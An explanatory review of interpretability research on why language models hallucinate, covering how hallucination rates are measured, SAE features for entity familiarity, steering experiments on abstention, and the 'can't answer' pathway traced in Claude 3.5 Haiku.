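# Mechanistic explanations of language model hallucination, and whether they have reduced it

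## What a hallucination is and how a reduction is measured

A hallucination is a fluent, specific statement by a language model that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. They choose each piece using probabilities learned from a huge amount of existing writing, which doesn't guarantee that the result is true. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

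Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside language models, have proposed several mechanisms behind hallucinations, and some have gone on to build detectors, interventions and training methods. The practical question is whether this work has reduced hallucination more than simpler remedies, such as training a model to say "I don't know" or giving it a search engine. This is hard to answer clearly because a model can make fewer false statements just by making fewer statements, and published "hallucination rates" use at least three different denominators.

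### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

Sometimes the user supplies a text and the model misstates what it says. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, or a failure of faithfulness, and a reader can check for it by comparing the summary with the article. In other cases the model has no text to consult and makes a false claim when answering from what it retained from training. The same paper's example is a claim that the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, went extinct in 1885. This is usually called an extrinsic hallucination or a factuality hallucination, and checking for it requires an outside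 source.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination by whether an answer is consistent with what the model had access to, rather than whether it is true. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, but it fits the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place there. The definition is coherent, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data needed to apply it. Bang and colleagues therefore write their questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume most advanced models saw in training.

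Studies of internal mechanisms mostly use a cruder test. They ask short factual questions without supplying a document and count an answer as hallucinated if it doesn't match the reference answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a failed match may mean that the list of accepted answers left out a valid one. In the benchmark of Bang and colleagues, a check on a subset found 97.2% of the automatically written reference answers correct, and the model that graded the responses judged correctness accurately about 96% of the time. These figures are decent, but the remaining errors are a reason to be suspicious of any method whose whole advantage is two or three points.

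A wrong answer from memory can also arise in two quite different ways. The model may never have picked up the fact, or it may have the fact and produce something else anyway. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate these by asking each question directly and repeatedly. If the model consistently fails, they put the error down to ignorance. If it consistently succeeds, they ask again in a differently worded setting with the same meaning, and a wrong answer there is an error despite knowledge. They also record how much probability the model gave to its answer, since either sort of error can come with high or low certainty. (A wrong answer with high probability is a confident error, although "high" depends on a threshold that each study picks for itself.)

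Adjusting a model's internals might recover a fact the model has stored, but if the fact is missing, the model can only decline to answer or look it up. How often models get stored facts wrong has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends a good deal on how the experiment tests whether a fact is stored.

### Inside a language model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does further computation in units called neurons, and adds the results to the vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token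 in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, and repeats the process.

Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all these numbers. Working out what they stand for is difficult, and researchers mostly use a few tools to do it.

A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that appears to stand for a recognisable concept, such as a particular city or the French language. A hidden state $h$ contains more or less of a feature depending on how far it points in that direction. Models seem to pack many more features into a hidden state than it has numbers, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites the hidden state as

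$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_K d_K$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are directions in a dictionary with thousands or even millions of entries, and the $f_i$ are the strengths of each. Training rewards the network for an accurate copy and penalises it for using many entries at once, so nearly all the strengths come out as zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts that make an entry active and give it a label. The labels are human guesses, and the copy is never exact.

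To build a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from, say, a thousand answers, marks each answer true or false, and fits a small classifier to predict the mark from the hidden state. For a linear probe, the output is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, the weights $w$ and offset $b$ are fitted, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in that dataset, but not that the model uses this information.

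The logit lens decodes the hidden state at an intermediate layer as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranking of next tokens at that depth. Researchers can use it to track how an answer forms from layer to layer. But early layers do not have to represent information in the same format as the last layer, so an unclear ranking there may be due more to the lens than to the model.

In steering, the researcher intervenes while the model is running. After finding a direction $v$, they either replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, or subtract the component of $h$ along $v$. Then they see what the model writes.

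A mechanistic account of hallucination names internal parts of a model and predicts what will happen when someone changes them. Steering is the most direct way to test those predictions. Suppose the claim is that a certain feature causes a model to answer questions about people instead of declining. Then adding the feature while the model processes an invented name should produce a made-up biography, removing it for a famous name should produce a refusal, and steering equally strongly in a random direction should do neither. Failed predictions count against the account. If the predictions hold, they are strong evidence for it but not conclusive, because a strong enough push can change the output by a route that the model never takes by itself.

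Many good explanations of hallucination are not mechanistic in this sense. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. This prediction is quantitative but doesn't refer to any layer, feature or neuron. Their argument applies even to models that don't work by predicting the next word.

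The initial training in that result is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not especially likely to answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for preferred responses. Developers can use post-training to teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring at this stage teaches it to guess if "I don't know" gets no credit. A mechanism that researchers find in a post-trained model may not exist in the base model.

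### Fewer hallucinations, out of what?

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know." Once a model can abstain, "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning.

Suppose Model A answers 1,000 questions, getting 600 right and 400 wrong. On the same questions, Model B gets 500 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 350. The last column of the table shows what happens if Model A also abstains on 350 randomly chosen questions.

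| | Model A | Model B | Model A, abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 | 390 |
| Wrong | 400 | 150 | 260 |
| Abstained | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 15% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 30% | 43% |

Model B does better on every rate, by 17 to 70 points. The lottery column is more worrying, because two of Model A's three hallucination rates have dropped sharply even though it has learned nothing about the world or about its own limits.

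If Model B is Model A with an abstention method added, the method removed 250 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Declining 350 questions at random would have removed 140 wrong answers and 210 right ones. So more than half of the reduction in wrong answers required no self-knowledge, and the other 110 reflect some skill in choosing which questions to decline.

All three denominators are in current use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, divides wrong answers by all questions. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The improvement is real but smaller than the raw comparison suggests. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it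 attempted only 48% of the questions, its error rate would have fallen to about 36%, which accounts for roughly 39 of the 49 points. Compared with random abstention, the newer model gave about ten points fewer wrong answers and about ten points more right ones.

Models with similar knowledge can also have different hallucination rates. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about named entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.80% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because they abstained at different rates.

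Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions attempted. Random abstention does not change this rate, as the table shows, but a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest scores a perfect 0%. So they also report a refusal rate, though models can be hard to rank on the two rates together. On their short questions, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in 27% of the answers it attempted, the lowest figure of the 13 models, but it refused 57% of the questions. GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of its attempts and refused only 4%. It therefore gave far more false answers than Llama, but also far more true ones (53% of all questions against 32%). Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does.

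The third denominator comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their formula is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

with $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is a sensible thing to want to know. But because correct answers drop out of the denominator, the figure can move a lot when little has changed for the user. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Accuracy had meanwhile gone from 65.4% to 67.2%. Working backwards, the share of all questions that each model got wrong was about 24% for the new model and 22%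 for the old one. A nine-point deterioration on one definition is a two-point deterioration on another.

Some benchmarks combine results into one number. The main score in AA-Omniscience is correct answers minus incorrect ones, per hundred questions. Model A scores 20, Model B scores 35, and Model A with its lottery scores 13, which seems like the right order. The score works less well for weak models, because a model that is wrong more often than right can improve its score by abstaining at random. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

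Long answers have to be scored claim by claim, since a biography may contain thirty claims of which four are false. Bang and colleagues have a model split each response into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia, then report the average share that Wikipedia supports. For GPT-4o this was 71%. A model could inflate that share by writing only one safe sentence, which is a form of abstention, so they also count supported claims against a target of 32 per response.

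### Calibration and detection

Two more measures turn up constantly in this literature, and neither counts false statements.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The confidence may be a number that the model states or one that researchers compute from its probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compute

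$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. If 200 out of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 90% and only 70% of them are right, that group adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the total. Zero is perfect.

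Detection means telling hallucinated answers from correct ones by means of some score $s$, whether it comes from a probe, from the model's own doubt or from anything else. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{hall}} > s_{\text{corr}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{hall}} = s_{\text{corr}})$$

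Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the 1,000-question example, Model B's abstentions can be treated as flags on Model A's answers. They flag 250 of the 400 wrong answers and 100 of the 600 right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. The lottery, which flags 35% of both the wrong and the right answers, has an AUROC of 0.5.

A model can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but identical confidences can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it still makes all 400 errors. If it instead assigns 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, confidence separates the two perfectly and the AUROC is 1. But it still makes the 400 errors, its ECE is a poor 0.39, and a user who takes the confidences at face value will believe every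 answer. A model that gets 950 questions right and assigns 50% confidence to every answer makes very few false statements, but its ECE is 0.45 and its AUROC is 0.5.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that calibration can conflict with truthfulness. It sets out to prove that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Calibration here concerns the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, not its confidence in an answer. The result doesn't mean that every chatbot must hallucinate, since, as OpenAI observes, a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues mention the limiting case of a model that answers every prompt with "I don't know", which makes no errors but is useless as a model of language.

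A hallucination detector with a good AUROC reduces false statements only if its score is used to withhold answers, look them up or retrain the model. If answers are withheld, somebody has to choose a threshold, which determines how many correct answers are withheld along with the wrong ones.

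## Features that mark an entity as familiar

A model would be less likely to make up a birthday, as DeepSeek-V3 did, if it had an internal signal for whether it recognises a name and used that signal to decide when to abstain. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found SAE features that look like such a signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), and steering with them changes how often a model abstains. Other researchers have since found similar signals in newer models. It is much less certain whether models normally rely on these signals, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer.

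### Sorting names and scoring features

Ferrando and colleagues started with about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the completions with the database. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

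They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name, where the model has just read the whole name, and ran it through Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs covering every layer. For each feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they worked out the share of known entities on which the feature was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones:

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

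A feature active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown films would score 0.7 on films. For features that mark unknown entities, the known percentage is subtracted from the unknown one. To find features that work for all four types, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types, so one that scored 0.9 on films and 0.1 on songs would count as at most 0.1. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random text. The best general features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores climbed until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

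The top-scoring known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and its unknown-entity counterpart is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested both on 800 held-out entities and got AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the other, which are good for single features but far from perfect. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on only 6% of them, as it should be, but the unknown-entity feature was active on just 53%.

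Ferrando and colleagues compared feature activity with token probability across ordinary web text and found correlations no higher than 0.07. This rules out the simplest version of another explanation, that the features track how predictable a token is, as "Men" is after "12 Angry".

### Steering toward abstention and toward invention

The main steering test used 100 questions about unknown entities and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature at every token from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, the model abstained on nearly all of them. Adding the known-entity feature reduced abstentions only slightly.

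The most striking demonstrations are single examples. The model declined a question about a well-known basketball player when the unknown-entity feature was added. When the known-entity feature was added, it invented an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained so often on unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues also used known ones to show the effect of the unknown-entity feature. Adding that feature increased its abstentions, but adding the known-entity feature did not reduce them. The evidence that these features can make models abstain was therefore stronger than the evidence that they can make models hallucinate.

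These pushes are very large, with the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to. In one example, Gemma is asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, it answers Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replies that it lacks access to such information, and at 400, the bottom of the range used in the main test, that it can't find a player of that name. At 500 it starts describing him as a professional soccer player, and by 1,200 the reply begins with a stray fragment of a word.

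Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no layer could add to the hidden state along the unknown-entity direction, and the model abstained far less often. This is in one respect better evidence than the steering, because it adds nothing unnatural to the hidden state.

It is a little surprising that these features work in a chat model, because Gemma Scope's SAEs learned them from the base model, while Google encouraged abstention during post-training, using examples chosen for that purpose. They probably still work because post-training starts from the base model's weights and leaves many internal directions roughly unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the base model already had a signal for familiar names and that post-training connected it to abstention.

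If so, some models should recognize familiar names without using that signal to decide when to abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found three that fit this description. Probes on the largest model from each of four families separated real Polish names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained in 1,600 answers each. Google's Gemma-4-12B abstained on 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, and on 3% of its answers about cities. It seems to have learned to be careful about biographies rather than about unfamiliar names specifically. Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make the other three models abstain.

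### How an unfamiliar name might interrupt recall

Earlier research on factual recall suggests how the features could affect an answer. When a model processes a name of several tokens, its early layers gather information about the name at its last token. In later layers, attention heads, which copy information between tokens, carry the entity's attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another in layer 20 extracts "NBA".

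Ferrando and colleagues confirmed that Gemma works roughly this way by copying hidden states from a prompt about a known entity into a prompt about an unknown one. The output moved toward the known entity's answer. They also found that the attribute-carrying heads attend more to a name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowers this attention, even for a known entity, and adding the known-entity feature raises it.

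They compared these effects with those of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine, so the weak result may be due more to how they chose the feature than to the mechanism.

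If this account is right, the model retrieves less about an unfamiliar name, so fewer attributes reach the end of the prompt. It could then abstain or name a plausible city, and the attention results don't indicate which is more likely. Another mechanism is needed to explain how weak recall leads to "I don't know", and the default refusal pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a candidate.

### Whether the model uses the features

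Che and Li tested whether steering this strong reflects how the model normally works. They repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Then, on 400 more, they set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value at the last token of the entity's name.

| Edit to the unknown-entity feature | Value reached | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | about 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% |
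| Very high value, last token of the name only | about 117 | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| High but natural value, last token of the name only | about 15 | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The feature never went above 32 on unedited questions. Within that range it made almost no difference, with a rise of 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The original scoring also somewhat overstated the method's effect. Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by looking for stock phrases, a rule that counts 92% of the steered answers in the first row as abstentions. Che and Li used a grader model that they had checked against human labels, and it counted 79%.

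Next they matched 148 questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. If the unknown-entity feature caused this gap, copying its value from the unknown question into the matched known question should reproduce most of the gap, but it reproduced 12%. The same test with the known-entity feature reproduced 5%, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

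This doesn't entirely refute the original claim, because the sample is small and an edit at one token can miss a computation that the model spreads over many. Che and Li show this with a direction for refusing instructions. Zeroing it at one token and layer lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues also acts at every token and layer, and its effect is still evidence that something along the unknown-entity direction matters. But it seems unlikely that one feature at the end of a name switches abstention on.

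Familiarity may instead be spread over many features. To test this, Che and Li subtracted the average hidden state for unknown entities from the average for known ones to get a single direction that doesn't depend on an SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the position along this direction from unknown questions into known ones reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma, the first intervention reproduced 27% of the gap and the second removed 61%. One plausible explanation for the Llama result is that the direction is enough to trigger abstention, but other parts of the model carry the same information, so removing it changes little.

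Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B with a similarly built direction. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised abstention on 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering toward "familiar" lowered it on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. Random directions of the same size only garbled the output. This is the clearest demonstration that steering can both raise and lower abstention, but it covers one model and one kind of entity, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it. The steering was again strong and continued throughout the answer.

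Replications have mostly confirmed that the signal exists, but not that it is useful. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model tuned for reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.81, not statistically different from an ordinary linear probe's. According to Che and Li, steering with that single feature did not improve calibration, and removing several features at once increased hallucination. They also cite Galeone and colleagues (2026), who found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that controls refusal.

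### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

The sorting rule can label an entity "known" even when the model cannot give a particular fact about it. For example, a film counts as "known" after two right answers about attributes that include director, genre, cast and running time, so the model may still be unable to give its running time.

On the familiarity account, a model asked which primary school a famous footballer attended makes one up because its known-entity feature is active, so it doesn't abstain. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found something similar with an easier task, asking four Bielik models to describe 42 famous athletes in one sentence each. A probe separated the famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more. But from the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (11 billion), the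 models described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes correctly in all five attempts. More lenient marking gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete but added false achievements, such as a world championship that Robert Lewandowski never won.

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because the subject is familiar. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that its training text often mentions alongside him. A familiarity signal can't flag this error, because Obama is a very familiar name. To find errors driven by an association with the subject, they blocked attention to the subject's name and counted the wrong answers for which the model's output changed more than it did for the average correct answer. In Llama-3-8B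 these were 16% of all wrong answers, but about 29% of wrong answers about the most popular subjects. Training models to abstain on this kind of error worked only 33% of the time, against 82% for errors without a strong association.

Familiarity seems to attach to a name rather than to a person. A question about an accountant called Michael Jordan should activate the known-entity feature unless the rest of the prompt makes clear who he is, and the model may then answer about the basketball player. This is only a prediction, because these experiments weren't designed to test two people who share a name. Che and Li tested the opposite case, one entity with two names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when questions about the same facts used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name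 prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none of it. So something in the hidden state at the end of a familiar name makes facts easier to retrieve, but it doesn't appear to be the known-entity feature.

A familiarity signal errs in the other direction when a name is unknown but the context makes the answer guessable. A model that has never seen the name of a small Polish village may still infer from the spelling that it is in Poland, and a policy of abstaining on unfamiliar names would lose that correct answer. "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature even though most people would see who was meant. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might correctly guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, which could give the entity the wrong label. Spelling also partly indicates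 whether a name is real. In the study of four model families, Brzezinka found that a classifier using only letter sequences separated real Polish names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79.

A signal about the particular answer would avoid some of these problems, and Ferrando and colleagues searched for one separately. They dropped questions that chat models declined and took the hidden state just before the answer began. Then they looked for features whose strength differed most consistently between questions the model then got right and those it got wrong. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model with 18 layers, had an AUROC of 0.73, about the same as Model B's abstentions in the 1,000-question example. It is also active on text about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The result covers films, cities and songs but not players,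 because the model declined almost every question about them.

### Abstentions counted, hallucinations mostly not

Ferrando and colleagues, like Che and Li, count abstentions, mainly on questions about unknown entities, where abstaining is nearly always the right choice. Neither study reports a hallucination rate that fell while correct answers held steady. Steering also makes models decline questions about entities they know, and neither study measured how many correct answers would be lost on an ordinary mix of questions. A constant push toward abstention is equally strong for every name, so it is closer to Model A's lottery than to self-knowledge.

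Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, isolated other directions associated with invented facts about unknown entities and could also steer with them. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, build the effect of steering into a model's weights. Brzezinka measured something close to a hallucination rate in Gemma-4-12B, the share of obscure and invented athletes for whom the model wrote a fluent biography. It rose from 27% to 100% when steering toward "familiar" eliminated abstention.

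## The default "can't answer" pathway and its suppression

A signal for familiar names can prevent a made-up answer only if it affects whether the model says "I don't know". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. According to the paper, Claude has an internal tendency to decline whenever it answers a user, and recognising the subject of the question cancels that tendency. Claude can therefore hallucinate when it recognises the subject but doesn't have the answer.

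### How an attribution graph works

Single neurons in Claude respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model from parts that are easier to label. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and has 30 million features. Unlike an SAE, which rewrites a hidden state, a transcoder receives the same input as a layer's neurons and predicts their output. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to later layers. The predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add an error term for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copy Claude's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed.

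With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

and a negative value means that $s$ inhibits $t$. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt as points and these contributions as arrows, leading to a chosen output token. The researchers remove the weak arrows, group features with related meanings by hand, and look for a chain of steps. This takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers.

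The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by editing the features while Claude itself is running. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When a user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him, which is right because Batkin is invented. Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sports push Claude to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder toward the apology. In other texts, these features are active when the Assistant (the role Claude plays in a dialogue) questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information.

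The "can't answer" features get some of their input directly from features that fire on almost any dialogue between a human and an Assistant. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate a group of "unknown name" features, which provide further input. The researchers infer that Claude assumes by default that it can't answer, and that it treats any name as unfamiliar unless other features intervene. The label "unknown name" depends on this inference, because the features fire consistently on last names and someone who looked only at where they are active might well call them surname features.

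When the question is about Michael Jordan, Claude answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which fire when someone asks the Assistant about things it is likely to know. This group inhibits the "can't answer" features. A standard attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so the researchers had to compare the Jordan and Batkin prompts to find which ones Jordan's name had suppressed. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were both at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin prompt.

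The proposal is roughly a subtraction:

$$C = \max(0,\; D + U - K)$$

Here $C$ is the activity of the "can't answer" features, $D$ is the excitation from the dialogue format, $U$ is the excitation from the "unknown name" features and $K$ is the inhibition from the "known answer" group. This formula simplifies the account, because $K$ also lowers $U$, and the study doesn't estimate the terms separately. It predicts that raising $K$ or lowering $U$ or $C$ should make Claude name a sport for Batkin, and that the opposite edits should make it decline to name Jordan's.

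The table lists the edits that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports and their results. Without edits, Claude had a 99.7% probability of beginning a refusal for Batkin and a 99.9% probability of saying "Basketball" for Jordan. The strengths are multiples of the features' usual activity.

| Question | Features edited | Strength | Likely first words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
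| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | 91% for an opening that leads to "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

The Batkin results are the most persuasive because each of the three edits replaced a near-certain refusal with a guess, even though none of them is related to chess. One would expect this if the features control whether Claude answers and other parts of the model choose the answer.

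The final row shows a failed prediction. Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "unknown name" features for Jordan as far as they could, but Claude's output broke down before it produced a refusal. At +20×, the "can't answer" features remained at about 8% of their Batkin level. Turning the "unknown name" features down for Batkin had cut the "can't answer" features to 7%, so lowering the first set seems to suppress the second, but raising it doesn't seem to activate them. Perhaps Jordan's "known answer" features, which stayed fully active, counteracted the edit. In Gemma 2, by contrast, adding Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature was enough to make the model decline a question about a famous player.

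The strengths of the edits are also a problem, as they were in Gemma. A transcoder feature's activity is never below zero, so setting it to −20 times its usual value puts Claude in a state that it never reaches by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the strengths they needed were "quite high" and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also generally tried an edit at several layers and kept the layer with the largest effect, which favours impressive results.

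*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose true workings were known, cross-layer transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. The usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this. The same problem may affect the supposed default in Claude, which is a one-step connection from features for dialogue to features for "can't answer". The edits support the idea that "can't answer" features influence refusal, but they don't test whether that connection is direct.

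### Andrej Karpathy and the misfire hypothesis

The researchers caused all the hallucinations described so far. To find a natural one, they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he had no part in writing.

For comparison, the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous and co-wrote the study. Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name one. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. When the researchers raised them to +5×, Claude described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still didn't give a title. At +15×, it described him as an American author whose famous works included "The Batson Principle", on ethics in business. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features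 were already almost off at +5×, so something else in Claude was probably still preventing it from giving a title.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known answer" features down, the inhibited features became more active. At −10×, Claude refused, saying that it couldn't name a specific paper without more context and that Karpathy had written many influential ones.

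This is the evidence for what Anthropic calls a "misfire". The features that should activate when Claude knows the answer respond partly to a familiar name, and they switch off the refusal before anything has established that Claude knows the answer. Claude then has to produce a title and picks a plausible one. This mechanism explains why Claude answered, but not why it chose that particular paper.

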